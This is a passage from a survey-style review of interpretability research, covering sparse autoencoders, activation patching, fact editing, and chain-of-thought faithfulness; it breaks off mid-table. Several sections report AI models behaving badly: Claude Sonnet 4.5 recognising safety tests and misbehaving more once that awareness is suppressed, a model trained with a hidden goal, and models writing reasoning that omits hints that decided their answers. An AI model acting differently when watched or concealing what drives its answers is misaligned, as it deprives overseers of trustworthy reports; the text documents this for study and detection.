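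The loss used to train a sparse autoencoder does not reward features for being understandable to people or for being used by the model. Researchers label the features after training, usually by reading the texts on which each feature is most active. When researchers used the same procedure on one BERT neuron, they found a different convincing meaning in each of three collections of text.

### Monosemanticity and the Golden Gate Bridge

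Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to a small one-layer language model in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They trained an SAE with 4,096 features on a layer of 512 neurons and found features for Arabic script, DNA sequences and other kinds of text. A rater scored how interpretable the neurons and features were on a scale up to 14. The median feature scored 12 and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. When the researchers increased the activation of some features, the model wrote the corresponding kind of text.

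Researchers did not know whether this would work on a large model until May 2024, when Templeton and colleagues published *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Their largest SAE had about 34 million features and was trained on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Some features responded to the same idea in several languages and in images, although the SAE was trained only on text. Others seemed related to deception, flattery or security flaws in code.

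One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers fixed the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge. Anthropic put this version online for a day. When asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. People shared its answers widely, mostly because they were funny. The demonstration probably did more than any paper to make SAEs known outside the field.

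It was also decent evidence, because the researchers had changed the feature and seen the predicted change in behaviour, which no one had done for the cat neuron. But they had picked one striking feature out of millions and pushed it far beyond any value it normally takes. They also hadn't shown that they needed an SAE to find the bridge. A researcher who already has the bridge in mind can average the model's activations on texts about it, subtract the average on other texts, and add the difference to the model's activations. Comparisons with simple methods like this came later.

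Laboratories invested heavily in the meantime. Google DeepMind's interpretability team listed scaling SAEs to larger models as one of its two main goals.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied to SAEs the test that guided backpropagation had failed. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. If the usual scores measure what a model has learned, they should be much lower for the random copies.

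The random copies came in three versions. One had new random weights of about the same magnitude as the trained ones, another kept the trained word vectors but randomized the other weights in the same way, and the third was the model before its first training step. As a control, the researchers also gave the trained model a new random vector each time a word appeared, so that no word had a consistent representation. They trained each SAE on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the layer had dimensions and kept 32 of them active at a time.

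Nobody can label that many features by hand, so a language model does it. Heap and colleagues drew 100 features from each SAE and had Llama 3.1, a model with 70 billion parameters, write an explanation of each from examples. The same model was then given texts with some words marked and used only the explanation to judge whether the marked words activated the feature. Guessing would score 0.5 on this test, and a perfect score is 1.

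For the largest model tested, scores for the trained model and the random copies overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Measures of how well the SAEs reconstructed activations were also broadly similar for trained and random models.

The likely reason is that a random network preserves the sparse structure of its input. Suppose the word vectors are already mixtures of sparse features, x = Dz, where z is mostly zeros. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives (WD)z. The sparse z is unchanged, and an SAE can find the new feature directions as easily as the old ones. If a feature is active only on the word "the", the explanation "the word 'the'" is correct and predicts its activity very well, but the model didn't have to learn anything for the feature to exist. In toy experiments, random networks also seemed to make their inputs sparser, and Heap and colleagues left open which effect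 matters more.

They did find a difference between the models when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. They used entropy, which is 0 bits for a feature that is active on a single word and 3 bits for one spread evenly over eight. In the trained model, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. In the random copies, it was generally lower and didn't rise this way.

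The best reply to the experiment is its own finding that SAEs do find things in trained models that random models lack, though the standard scores miss them. Other evidence supports this view. The gap in scores between trained and random models was wider for the smaller Pythia models. Bricken and colleagues had found that such scores separated trained from random models with one layer, and Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. The experiment therefore shows that a high average score doesn't prove an SAE has found learned features, but it doesn't show that SAEs find none.

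### The cost of an imperfect copy

An SAE's reconstruction x̂ is never exactly x. Researchers can estimate how much is missing by replacing x with x̂ in the model and measuring how much worse the model predicts the next word.

In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time usually reduced a model's performance to about that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. This estimate was for one SAE at one layer. Studying a circuit of SAE features means inserting several at once, which could reduce performance further. In June 2024, OpenAI published an estimate for its largest SAE on GPT-4 that was similar to the milder figure, about a tenth of the computation.

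Many papers reported "loss recovered", which made the increase in loss look smaller because it compares the SAE with setting the activations to zero. Zeroing a layer damages the model so badly that almost any replacement looks good by comparison. Suppose a model has a prediction loss of 2.0, which rises to 2.5 with the SAE and to 12 with zeros. The SAE has recovered (12 − 2.5) / (12 − 2), or 95%, of the loss. But a rise of 0.5 means that the model's probability for the correct next word falls by about 39% on a typical word.

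Leo Gao, a researcher who works on SAEs, agreed that loss recovered gives misleadingly large numbers. Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, thought the point was probably right, but added that it is difficult to convert a loss into an amount of computation, and that SAEs could be useful despite poor reconstructions. Their usefulness depends on what they leave out. Bushnaq pointed out that an SAE could miss half of a model's features, or even 90%, and still raise the loss by only a fraction of a unit. Someone looking for signs of deception could not tell from the loss whether the SAE had missed the relevant feature.

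### Detecting a known concept

Reconstruction scores don't measure whether an SAE is useful in practice. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Kantamneni and colleagues, tested this with probes. A standard linear probe uses all of a layer's activations, while an SAE probe uses only a few SAE features. If those features are real concepts, the SAE probe should be less likely to learn misleading patterns in the data.

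The researchers collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks and made them difficult in four ways: very few training examples, far more examples of one class than the other, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. A good set of concepts should help most in these conditions. On average over the tasks, SAE probes did worse than logistic regression, a standard linear probe, in all four conditions.

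SAE probes did win on some individual tasks, but *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that adding them to a collection of other methods didn't consistently improve it. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers say that promising results for SAEs misled them several times, then disappeared once they tried hard to find a good simple alternative. They had wanted SAEs to win, which makes the negative result easier to believe.

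Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind reported a similar failure in March 2025 on a task closer to safety work. They wanted to detect whether a user was asking for something harmful, even when the prompt included a jailbreak, text meant to get around a model's refusals. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. They trained probes on activations from Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters, using 4,046 prompts. They then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from different sources, with jailbreaks that weren't in the training data.

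The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe with a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe with about 20 features fit it and also did well on new prompts of the same kind. But it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks, where the researchers had hoped it would have an advantage. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half of that gap.

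They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, and it did significantly worse on the new jailbreaks. This suggests that the reconstructions, though close to the originals, had lost information about harmful intent. However, the researchers say the SAE probes may also have failed because the model doesn't represent harmful intent as one concept. In that case, the SAE could be working as intended while the linear probe picks up a mixture of many concepts. Under either explanation, a linear probe on the original activations is the better detector.

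### Steering and the features that steer

The Golden Gate demonstration suggested another use for SAEs, steering, in which a researcher changes a model's behaviour by adding to its activations. In January 2025, Wu, Arora and colleagues published AxBench, a benchmark that compares SAEs with other steering methods. They took 500 concepts from the descriptions of existing SAE features, which should have favoured SAEs if anything. The task was to make Gemma 2 models follow an instruction while bringing in a given concept.

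A language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a 0 on any of them made the overall score 0. A model that talked about a bridge whatever the question was would score badly. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning (further training). SAEs were not competitive at steering, and they also lost to simple methods in a second test, detecting the concepts in text.

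Part of the problem was the choice of features. A feature's label describes what activates it, which may differ from how the feature affects the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov found later in 2025 that choosing SAE features by their effect on the output made steering two to three times as effective. This made SAEs competitive with methods that learn from labeled examples, although prompting still requires almost no resources.

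In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), researchers asked a model for the color of grass and found two features that both seemed to mean "green". The features came from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates the computation across several layers. Suppressing the first feature changed the answer from "green" to "red", while suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature fed into features about color codes. When the researchers asked for green's hexadecimal code instead, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

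They then tested whether a language model could pick out the effective feature from groups of three to five that looked alike. They used ten groups and a score on which 0 is perfect and random ranking averages 0.5:

| Information about each feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the words it makes more likely | 0.446 |
| Texts, plus the later features it connects to | 0.381 |
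| All three | 0.355 |

The test covered only ten groups, and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary. Still, the first score is a reason to be cautious about any list of labeled features. When features looked alike, using the texts that activate them most to find the one that affected the output worked barely better than guessing.

### Looking for what nobody has thought of

Probes and most steering methods need examples of a concept, so researchers must already know what to look for. The best remaining argument for SAEs is that they don't need such examples. The DeepMind team that reported the negative results still thinks SAEs are good at finding unexpected things inside a model, such as features that track whether it has information about a person or place, and signs of planning.

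A fair test of whether researchers can discover something hidden in a model requires that someone else already know the answer. Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked four teams, who hadn't been told the goal, to find it. Three succeeded. Their tools included SAEs, but they could also question the model and search its training data, so their success can't be credited to SAEs alone.

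Smith and colleagues had a smaller success in their own project. Before the final comparison, they used SAE features to discover that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as how often they ended with a bracket, which could have helped a probe tell them apart. They cleaned up the data, which probably helped the linear probe too. But they thought they could have found the problem without SAEs given more time, and Kantamneni and colleagues had found that simple methods were about as good at this sort of debugging. It is reasonable to argue that SAEs are useful for discovery, but this claim needs to be tested against other methods as much as the claim about detection did.

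### What the tests refuted

These results count against different claims, so "SAEs don't work" is not an accurate summary. The experiments on random networks showed that good automatic labels don't prove an SAE has found something the network learned. The probing and steering studies found that SAEs were less useful on particular tasks than their users had hoped. That finding doesn't refute an explanation, and it could change with a better SAE or a different task.

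The most ambitious claim, that SAE features are the model's own basic concepts, now looks doubtful. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data with different random starting weights, and in one large case only about 30% of the features appeared in both, though a true list of concepts shouldn't depend on the starting weights. Features can also absorb one another. For example, a feature that seems to mean "starts with S" may not activate on "short" because a separate feature for that word activates instead. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) discuss other flaws in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Smith and colleagues consider it clear that current SAEs are far from finding a true set of concepts, and they aren't sure that one exists.

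This evidence doesn't settle whether superposition is real. An SAE can fail because the model has no well-defined set of features, or because it has one and the SAE is bad at finding it.

### The laboratories change direction

In March 2025, DeepMind's team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority and said that the field had probably over-invested in them. In December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reported that the team had also given up complete reverse-engineering of networks as its main goal. The team would instead choose problems that mattered for safety and use whatever method worked.

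They spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between how sparse an SAE is and how well it reconstructs activations, without knowing how much a given improvement mattered. They felt they had learned little in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* about whether SAEs could make activations interpretable, and far more from tests on practical tasks. They say they moved away from SAEs because the technique didn't seem useful enough to justify so much of the field's effort, "not because we thought the technique was useless".

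Their main example of the new approach came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing safety tests, partly because it had become good at recognising tests. When researchers found a direction in its activations for this awareness and subtracted it, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. SAE features did no better at this than simpler steering directions.

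Some readers of the essay objected that important discoveries seldom come from people who insist on a practical payoff within a few years. Nanda and colleagues accept that this might be true and that some researchers should keep pursuing the ambitious goal, as Leo Gao has argued. The disagreement is mostly about how to divide researchers' time, and the SAE results can't settle it because a promising method can still take years to become useful.

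Anthropic's team, which had done more than any other to promote SAEs, announced a similar shift a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but much of the reasoning is that newer models make interpretability more necessary. They can solve more problems without writing out their thinking, so reading their output catches less, and some have misbehaved in ways that require investigating their internals.

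Some newer tools produce text instead of a list of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. A fluent paragraph is even easier to believe than a labeled feature, and as with SAEs, the training rewards reconstruction but doesn't directly reward faithful explanations. The researchers therefore checked their audit findings with independent methods. Anthropic already uses similar tools in its monitoring, but Lindsey doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

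## Intervention experiments and their false positives, 2022–2026

Probes can find information in a model's activations that the model never uses. To find out what a model does use, researchers turned to interventions, in which they change the activations and measure the effect on the output. This tests an explanation more strictly than a heatmap or a probe does, because the explanation must correctly predict the effect. But an intervention can produce the predicted effect even when the explanation is wrong.

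### Activation patching on one prompt

The most common intervention is activation patching, in which researchers run a model on two inputs and copy some activations from one run into the other. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used it to look for where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, stores facts.

Each layer of such a model adds two outputs to the vector at every position in the text. One comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, and the other comes from a small network called an MLP, which processes each position separately. Researchers call the running total the residual stream.

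For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", the method takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so the model loses track of the subject and "Seattle" becomes unlikely.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise, but at one position and layer they put back the saved activations. The rest of the model then runs as usual.

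The effect of the patch is

P("Seattle" with noise and one state restored) − P("Seattle" with noise)

A large effect suggests that the restored activations carry information the model needs for its answer. Repeating the third run for every position and layer maps where that information is.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that position recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers look up facts about the subject, and that attention later copies them to the end of the prompt.

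### Editing a fact where the trace points

To test this, Meng and colleagues edited facts in those layers. Their method, ROME, treats one of the MLP's weight matrices, W, as a lookup table. A vector k represents the subject, and Wk is what the table returns for it. ROME replaces W with a new matrix Ŵ such that

Ŵk = v

where v is a vector that makes the model give the new answer. It chooses Ŵ to disturb the table's other entries as little as possible.

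After GPT-2 XL was edited to say that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, it wrote about him collaborating with the physician Joseph Lister, while its description of another physicist's field stayed the same. In a large test, edited models ranked the new answer above the old one essentially every time, and on 96.4% of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, they still ranked the right answer higher 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits generalized best in the middle layers, close to those that tracing had identified. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the facts are stored there.

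Their comparison used averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) instead checked 652 individual facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. ROME and a related method edit layers 4 to 9, but for many facts the trace pointed to other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If the traces showed where to edit, ROME should have worked better on facts whose trace was strong at the edited layer.

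It did not. At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in success each factor explained:

| Used to predict the success of an edit | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Layer edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Edits achieved over 96% of the possible improvement, on average, at every layer tested except the last. That left little variation for tracing to predict, which makes the weak correlation less surprising, but it also means that a successful edit is almost no evidence of where the model had stored the fact. The result held for other editing methods, another dataset and GPT-2 XL. Tracing predicted edit success slightly better when the edit had to produce the right answer from a noisy prompt, as in tracing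 itself, but it still explained only about 3% more of the variation.

Two claims turned out to be wrong: that successful editing confirms a traced location, and that tracing shows which layer to edit. Tracing's finding that middle MLP layers carry information about a fact at the end of the subject's name still stands. ROME still works as an editing method, and it works better at that position than at other words. Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact. Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that, because every layer adds to a running total, a strong enough addition at one layer can override what other layers have contributed.

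### Activating a dormant pathway

A whole layer represents many things at once, so researchers also patch single directions. If a and b are the activations from two runs and v is a direction of length 1, patching from a into b along v gives

b + (v · a − v · b)v

In 2023, Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradients to find a direction that changes the output in the desired way when patched. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that such a search can find a direction the model doesn't normally use.

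Their toy network has three neurons and simply returns its input x. The first neuron equals x, but the output ignores it. The second is dormant: it is always zero, though the output would include twice its value if it weren't. The third equals x and does the real work. The illusion needs only the two-dimensional plane of the first two neurons, where input 1 gives the point (1, 0) and input 5 gives (5, 0). These are the results of patching from the run with input 5 into the run with input 1:

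| Patch | Neurons afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| First neuron | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Second neuron | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Diagonal of the first two | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |
| Third neuron | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |

Patching either of the first two neurons alone does not change the output. But patching along their diagonal, v = (0.71, 0.71), moves the point from (1, 0) to (3, 2), which no ordinary input produces. The difference in the ignored neuron switches on the dormant one, and the output changes exactly as it would if the patch had targeted the place where the network stores x.

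Makelov and colleagues then looked for this in GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. In one, Mary and John go to a store and John hands over some milk, so the next word should be "Mary". Earlier work had found attention heads that detect which position the repeated name occupies, and heads in later layers that use that position to copy the other name. An MLP layer between them seemed to contribute little, but DAS found a direction in it that appeared to encode the position. In the table, a 100% shift would eliminate the model's average preference for the correct name, measured in log-odds.

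| What they patched | Shift towards the wrong name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Unlike the residual stream direction, the MLP direction depended mostly on a part that, like the first neuron in the toy network, has no effect on the next step of the computation. When the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with an even stronger effect.

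This could also explain the editing results. Makelov and colleagues showed that a ROME edit roughly equals intervening on one direction, and that nearly all the effect disappeared when they removed the ignored part of that direction. An edit could therefore work by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They argued that these directions reflect how networks spread information over many neurons. Activations naturally vary in ways that the next layer ignores, so even a genuine representation will usually include a part that the next layer ignores.

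Wu and colleagues illustrate this with the toy network. Removing the ignored part of the third neuron's direction, which the network actually uses to compute its output, reduces the patched output from 5 to 1.8, so the genuine direction fails the test too. This calculation leaves the shortened direction at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' code does, returns the output to 5. Wu and colleagues mistakenly say that rescaling would make the failure worse. But rescaling also returns the output to 5 for the illusory diagonal, so the rescaled test can't tell the two directions apart in this network. Their doubts about the test are therefore reasonable, even though the example doesn't work quite as they describe.

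Wu and colleagues also thought the evidence from GPT-2 was weak. The direction flipped only about 4% of answers, which they read as a failure to find anything. The log-odds measure can exaggerate an effect. If the right name's probability falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, that counts as a shift of about 50%, even though no answer changes. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a 50% shift from one component is still large, because several components usually contribute to the same signal. In a further experiment on facts, they had trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. Wu and colleagues objected that such a direction may only encode "give the other answer". This criticism is fair, but it doesn't apply to the experiment with names, which used new names and sentence templates for testing.

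Both teams found a good direction in the residual stream, so neither rejected the method as a whole. They disagreed partly about what the explanation is for. A direction that reliably changes the output is useful for controlling a model, whether or not the model normally uses it. Someone who wants to know how the model ordinarily reaches its answer needs more evidence. The success with random MLP weights is hard to reconcile with the idea that such a direction reveals something the layer learned.

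### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even when an intervention works, other explanations may pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined networks small enough for them to try every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could build XOR from simpler logical steps in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or check separately for "only the first" and "only the second".

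The researchers tried removing every possible combination of neurons and connections, and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each circuit's neurons as logical steps consistent with its activations, and found an average of 536 per circuit, or over 45,000 in total.

The researchers then worked in the other direction. They started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps under intervention. Both algorithms fit perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

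The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labeled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one such circuit. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, probably because it left the network less spare capacity.

XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from a little added noise, so it rules out far fewer explanations than a language task would. But the researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Nobody can run the full search on a language model, but it would be odd to assume without evidence that the problem disappears there.

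Having several explanations may not matter if they all make the same predictions, but it matters more when the model receives new kinds of input. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, give the example of a neuron that affects whether a translation uses masculine words. If every doctor in the data is male and every man is a doctor, the neuron could represent either "doctor" or "male", and only one of these would suggest that the model is biased. A sentence about a female doctor would help distinguish them. They also cite a sparse autoencoder feature for refusing requests, which researchers found in chat data but which failed to generalize to ordinary web text.

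### Maps that fit any network

DAS assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction or a flat subspace. Some concepts probably don't, which is a reason to allow more flexible maps between activations and the variables of a proposed algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this kind of test becomes meaningless if there is no limit on the map.

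In the task with names, a proposed algorithm might first work out the order of the names and then choose one. To test this algorithm, the researcher translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables, replaces the "order" variable with its value from another sentence, translates the variables back into activations, and runs the rest of the network. The score is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

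Sutter and colleagues showed that, under fairly mild conditions, some reversible map gives a perfect score for any algorithm and network that solve the same task. The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different activations, that each layer can lead to every possible output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps. Because no two inputs produce the same activations, a complicated enough map can treat each input separately and arrange its activations however the algorithm requires.

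The proof shows only that such a map exists, and the map might be so overfitted that it fails on new sentences. The experiments suggest that the problem also arises in practice. With a flexible map, the researchers scored 100% on held-out sentences from language models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. The flexible map had solved the task itself, much as a probe can memorize answers. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only after the model was trained, roughly in step with the model's own ability. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes the same comparison with random weights in its statistical framework.

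Limiting the search to linear maps reduces the risk of false positives but doesn't remove it. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some linear maps also find false pathways, which connect unrelated features so that they imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

### Backup components

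An intervention can also miss a component that matters. Makelov and colleagues cite McGrath and colleagues (2023) on backup behaviour in large language models, in which normally dormant components become active when researchers ablate an earlier one. GPT-2 Small has backup heads of this kind for copying names.

Suppose a head adds 3 to the model's score for "Mary", and a backup head adds 2 when the first is missing. Ablating the first head lowers the score by only 1, so the head looks a third as important as it is. Ablating both would lower the score by the full 3, but a researcher has to know about the backup to try it. A small effect from an ablation is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't normally use the component.

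### Six faulty measurements

Some false results come from the measurements themselves. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes six such cases from one research program on how language models refuse harmful requests and represent moral judgments. Each measurement returned a believable number and no error message.

| Measurement | False impression | Cause |
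|---|---|---|
| Moral content at the position where a model decides | It is absent | Even known moral directions scored below random ones there |
| One huge activation in Llama 3.1 | It distorts the reading of the decision | It occurs in the text of the request, not where the model decides |
| Comparison with random directions | No direction stands out | A few huge activations dominated the random directions |
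| Contributions of parts of OLMo 3 to refusal | They are about three times their true size | The calculation skipped a rescaling step |
| Arguments inserted into GPT-OSS's reasoning | They can cause refusals but not prevent them | The second test used requests the model already refused firmly |
| Effects of adding and removing harmful content | Llama can be pushed into refusing but not out of it | The measurement came after Llama had decided |

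The error with OLMo 3 is the simplest. Reblitz-Richardson measured how much the model's attention heads, MLPs and input vectors each added to the residual stream in the direction of refusal. The ratio of their sum to the total should have been 1, but it was 3.05. The result still passed the program's automatic check, which only required a ratio of at least 0.90. OLMo 3 rescales the output of each attention and MLP block before adding it to the residual stream, which the calculation had left out. Including the rescaling brought the ratio to 0.9999. It also raised the MLPs' share from 0.23 to 0.384, so the error had affected the parts' relative shares as well as their sizes. The check now also rejects ratios above 1.10.

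The last error in the table, an apparent difference in how two models decide whether to refuse, came from patching both at the same layer. A score measured whether adding harmful content to a request changed refusal more than removing it did. At layer 16, the score was +0.82 for Llama 3.1 and −0.20 for OLMo 3, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. But removing harmful content had a clear effect on Llama at layers 8, 12 and 14 and almost none at layer 16, which suggests that earlier layers had already determined whether the model would refuse. At layer 12, the scores were −0.28 and −0.54, a gap of about 0.26, compared with about 1.0 at layer 16.

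The confidence interval at layer 16 didn't reveal the problem because it measured the result's precision, not whether the layer was a sensible place to compare the models. All six cases come from one program, and each appeared in only one or two of its four models, so they don't show how common such errors are elsewhere.

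## Written reasoning taken as an account of the computation, 2022–2026

When given a hard question, a language model may write out several steps before its answer, and the steps often read like a person's working. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. Many people took it as the model's own record of how it reached its answer, but tests from 2023 onwards found that it can leave out what decided the answer.

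### Better answers from worked examples

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got models to write intermediate reasoning steps by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. One question described a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. The model answered 27 after an example that gave only an answer, but after an example that showed the working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. With eight worked examples, the largest GPT and PaLM models more than doubled their scores on a standard test of such problems.

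Wei and colleagues listed interpretability among the method's advantages, calling the chain of thought "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model" that suggests how the model might have reached an answer. They added that fully describing the computation remained an open question. Some later writers were less careful. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey of the field, says such explanations can be expected to be "adequately faithful since their outputs reflect the model's inherent reasoning", then cites evidence against this in its next paragraph.

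The hope was natural. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares the method to people thinking out loud, which often, though not always, gives some insight into how they reason. The written steps can also affect the answer, because each token a model writes becomes part of its input for the next. Wei and colleagues had some evidence of this. When the model wrote its reasoning after the answer, it did about as well as with no reasoning, and writing a row of dots instead of the steps didn't help either.

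Still, better answers show only that writing the steps helps. The answer may also depend on something in the prompt that the steps never mention, or the model may have reached it before writing the first step. Checking the logic of the steps doesn't rule out either possibility. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that had ended in the right answer and found 48 of them correct, but the model may still have found those answers another way.

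### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested this by arranging the multiple-choice options in the prompt so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. If this leads a model to choose B on a question where B is wrong, an accurate account of its reasoning should mention the pattern. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a critical review of this research, reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the favoured position, and that accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models never mentioned the position in their written reasoning, and instead wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

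The blog post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024) says this experiment rules out a naive picture in which the question determines the reasoning and the reasoning determines the answer. There must be another path from the prompt to the answer, although the written steps may also matter.

Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct version on reasoning models, which companies train to write long chains of thought. They put a hint such as "the answer is C" in the prompt and, when a model adopted that answer, checked whether its chain of thought mentioned using the hint. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. These rates depend a good deal on the experiment. In an earlier version of the review, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) cite a study by Chua and Evans in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the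 time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks that training.

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation in which a cosine came to 0.8, the value needed to reach 4. The derivation did not show that the model had worked backwards from the hint to get 0.8, but the researchers found this by tracing part of the computation inside the model.

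*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* reports similar behaviour without artificial, planted hints. Models separately answered pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", and sometimes argued coherently for "yes" to both. The rate of unfaithful pairs was 16.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 7.0% for ChatGPT-4o and 5.3% for DeepSeek-R1.

A reasoning model also produces two texts that can differ, the reasoning and the answer shown to the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight models. In 55.4% of the cases the model acknowledged the hint only in its reasoning, and in 11.8% it didn't acknowledge it anywhere. Someone reading only the answers would have learned of the hint in about a third of the cases. The reasoning acknowledged hints far more often than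 in Chen and colleagues' results, perhaps because the studies used different models, hints or standards for what counted as an acknowledgement.

### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, changed the reasoning instead of the question. They had a model with 175 billion parameters write 100 chains of thought for each question in eight multiple-choice tests. They then cut each chain off after each sentence in turn and had the model answer from what was left. If the answer stayed the same wherever they cut, the missing steps had not influenced it.

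In a second test, another model inserted a mistake into the first model's written reasoning, and the first model continued from there. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 0.24 × 0.3 = 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the inserted sentence gave 20% instead of 24%, the first model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

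These are the results for five of the tests. The first two columns of figures give, roughly, the share of answers that changed, averaged over all the places where the researchers cut the reasoning or inserted a mistake:

| Test | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
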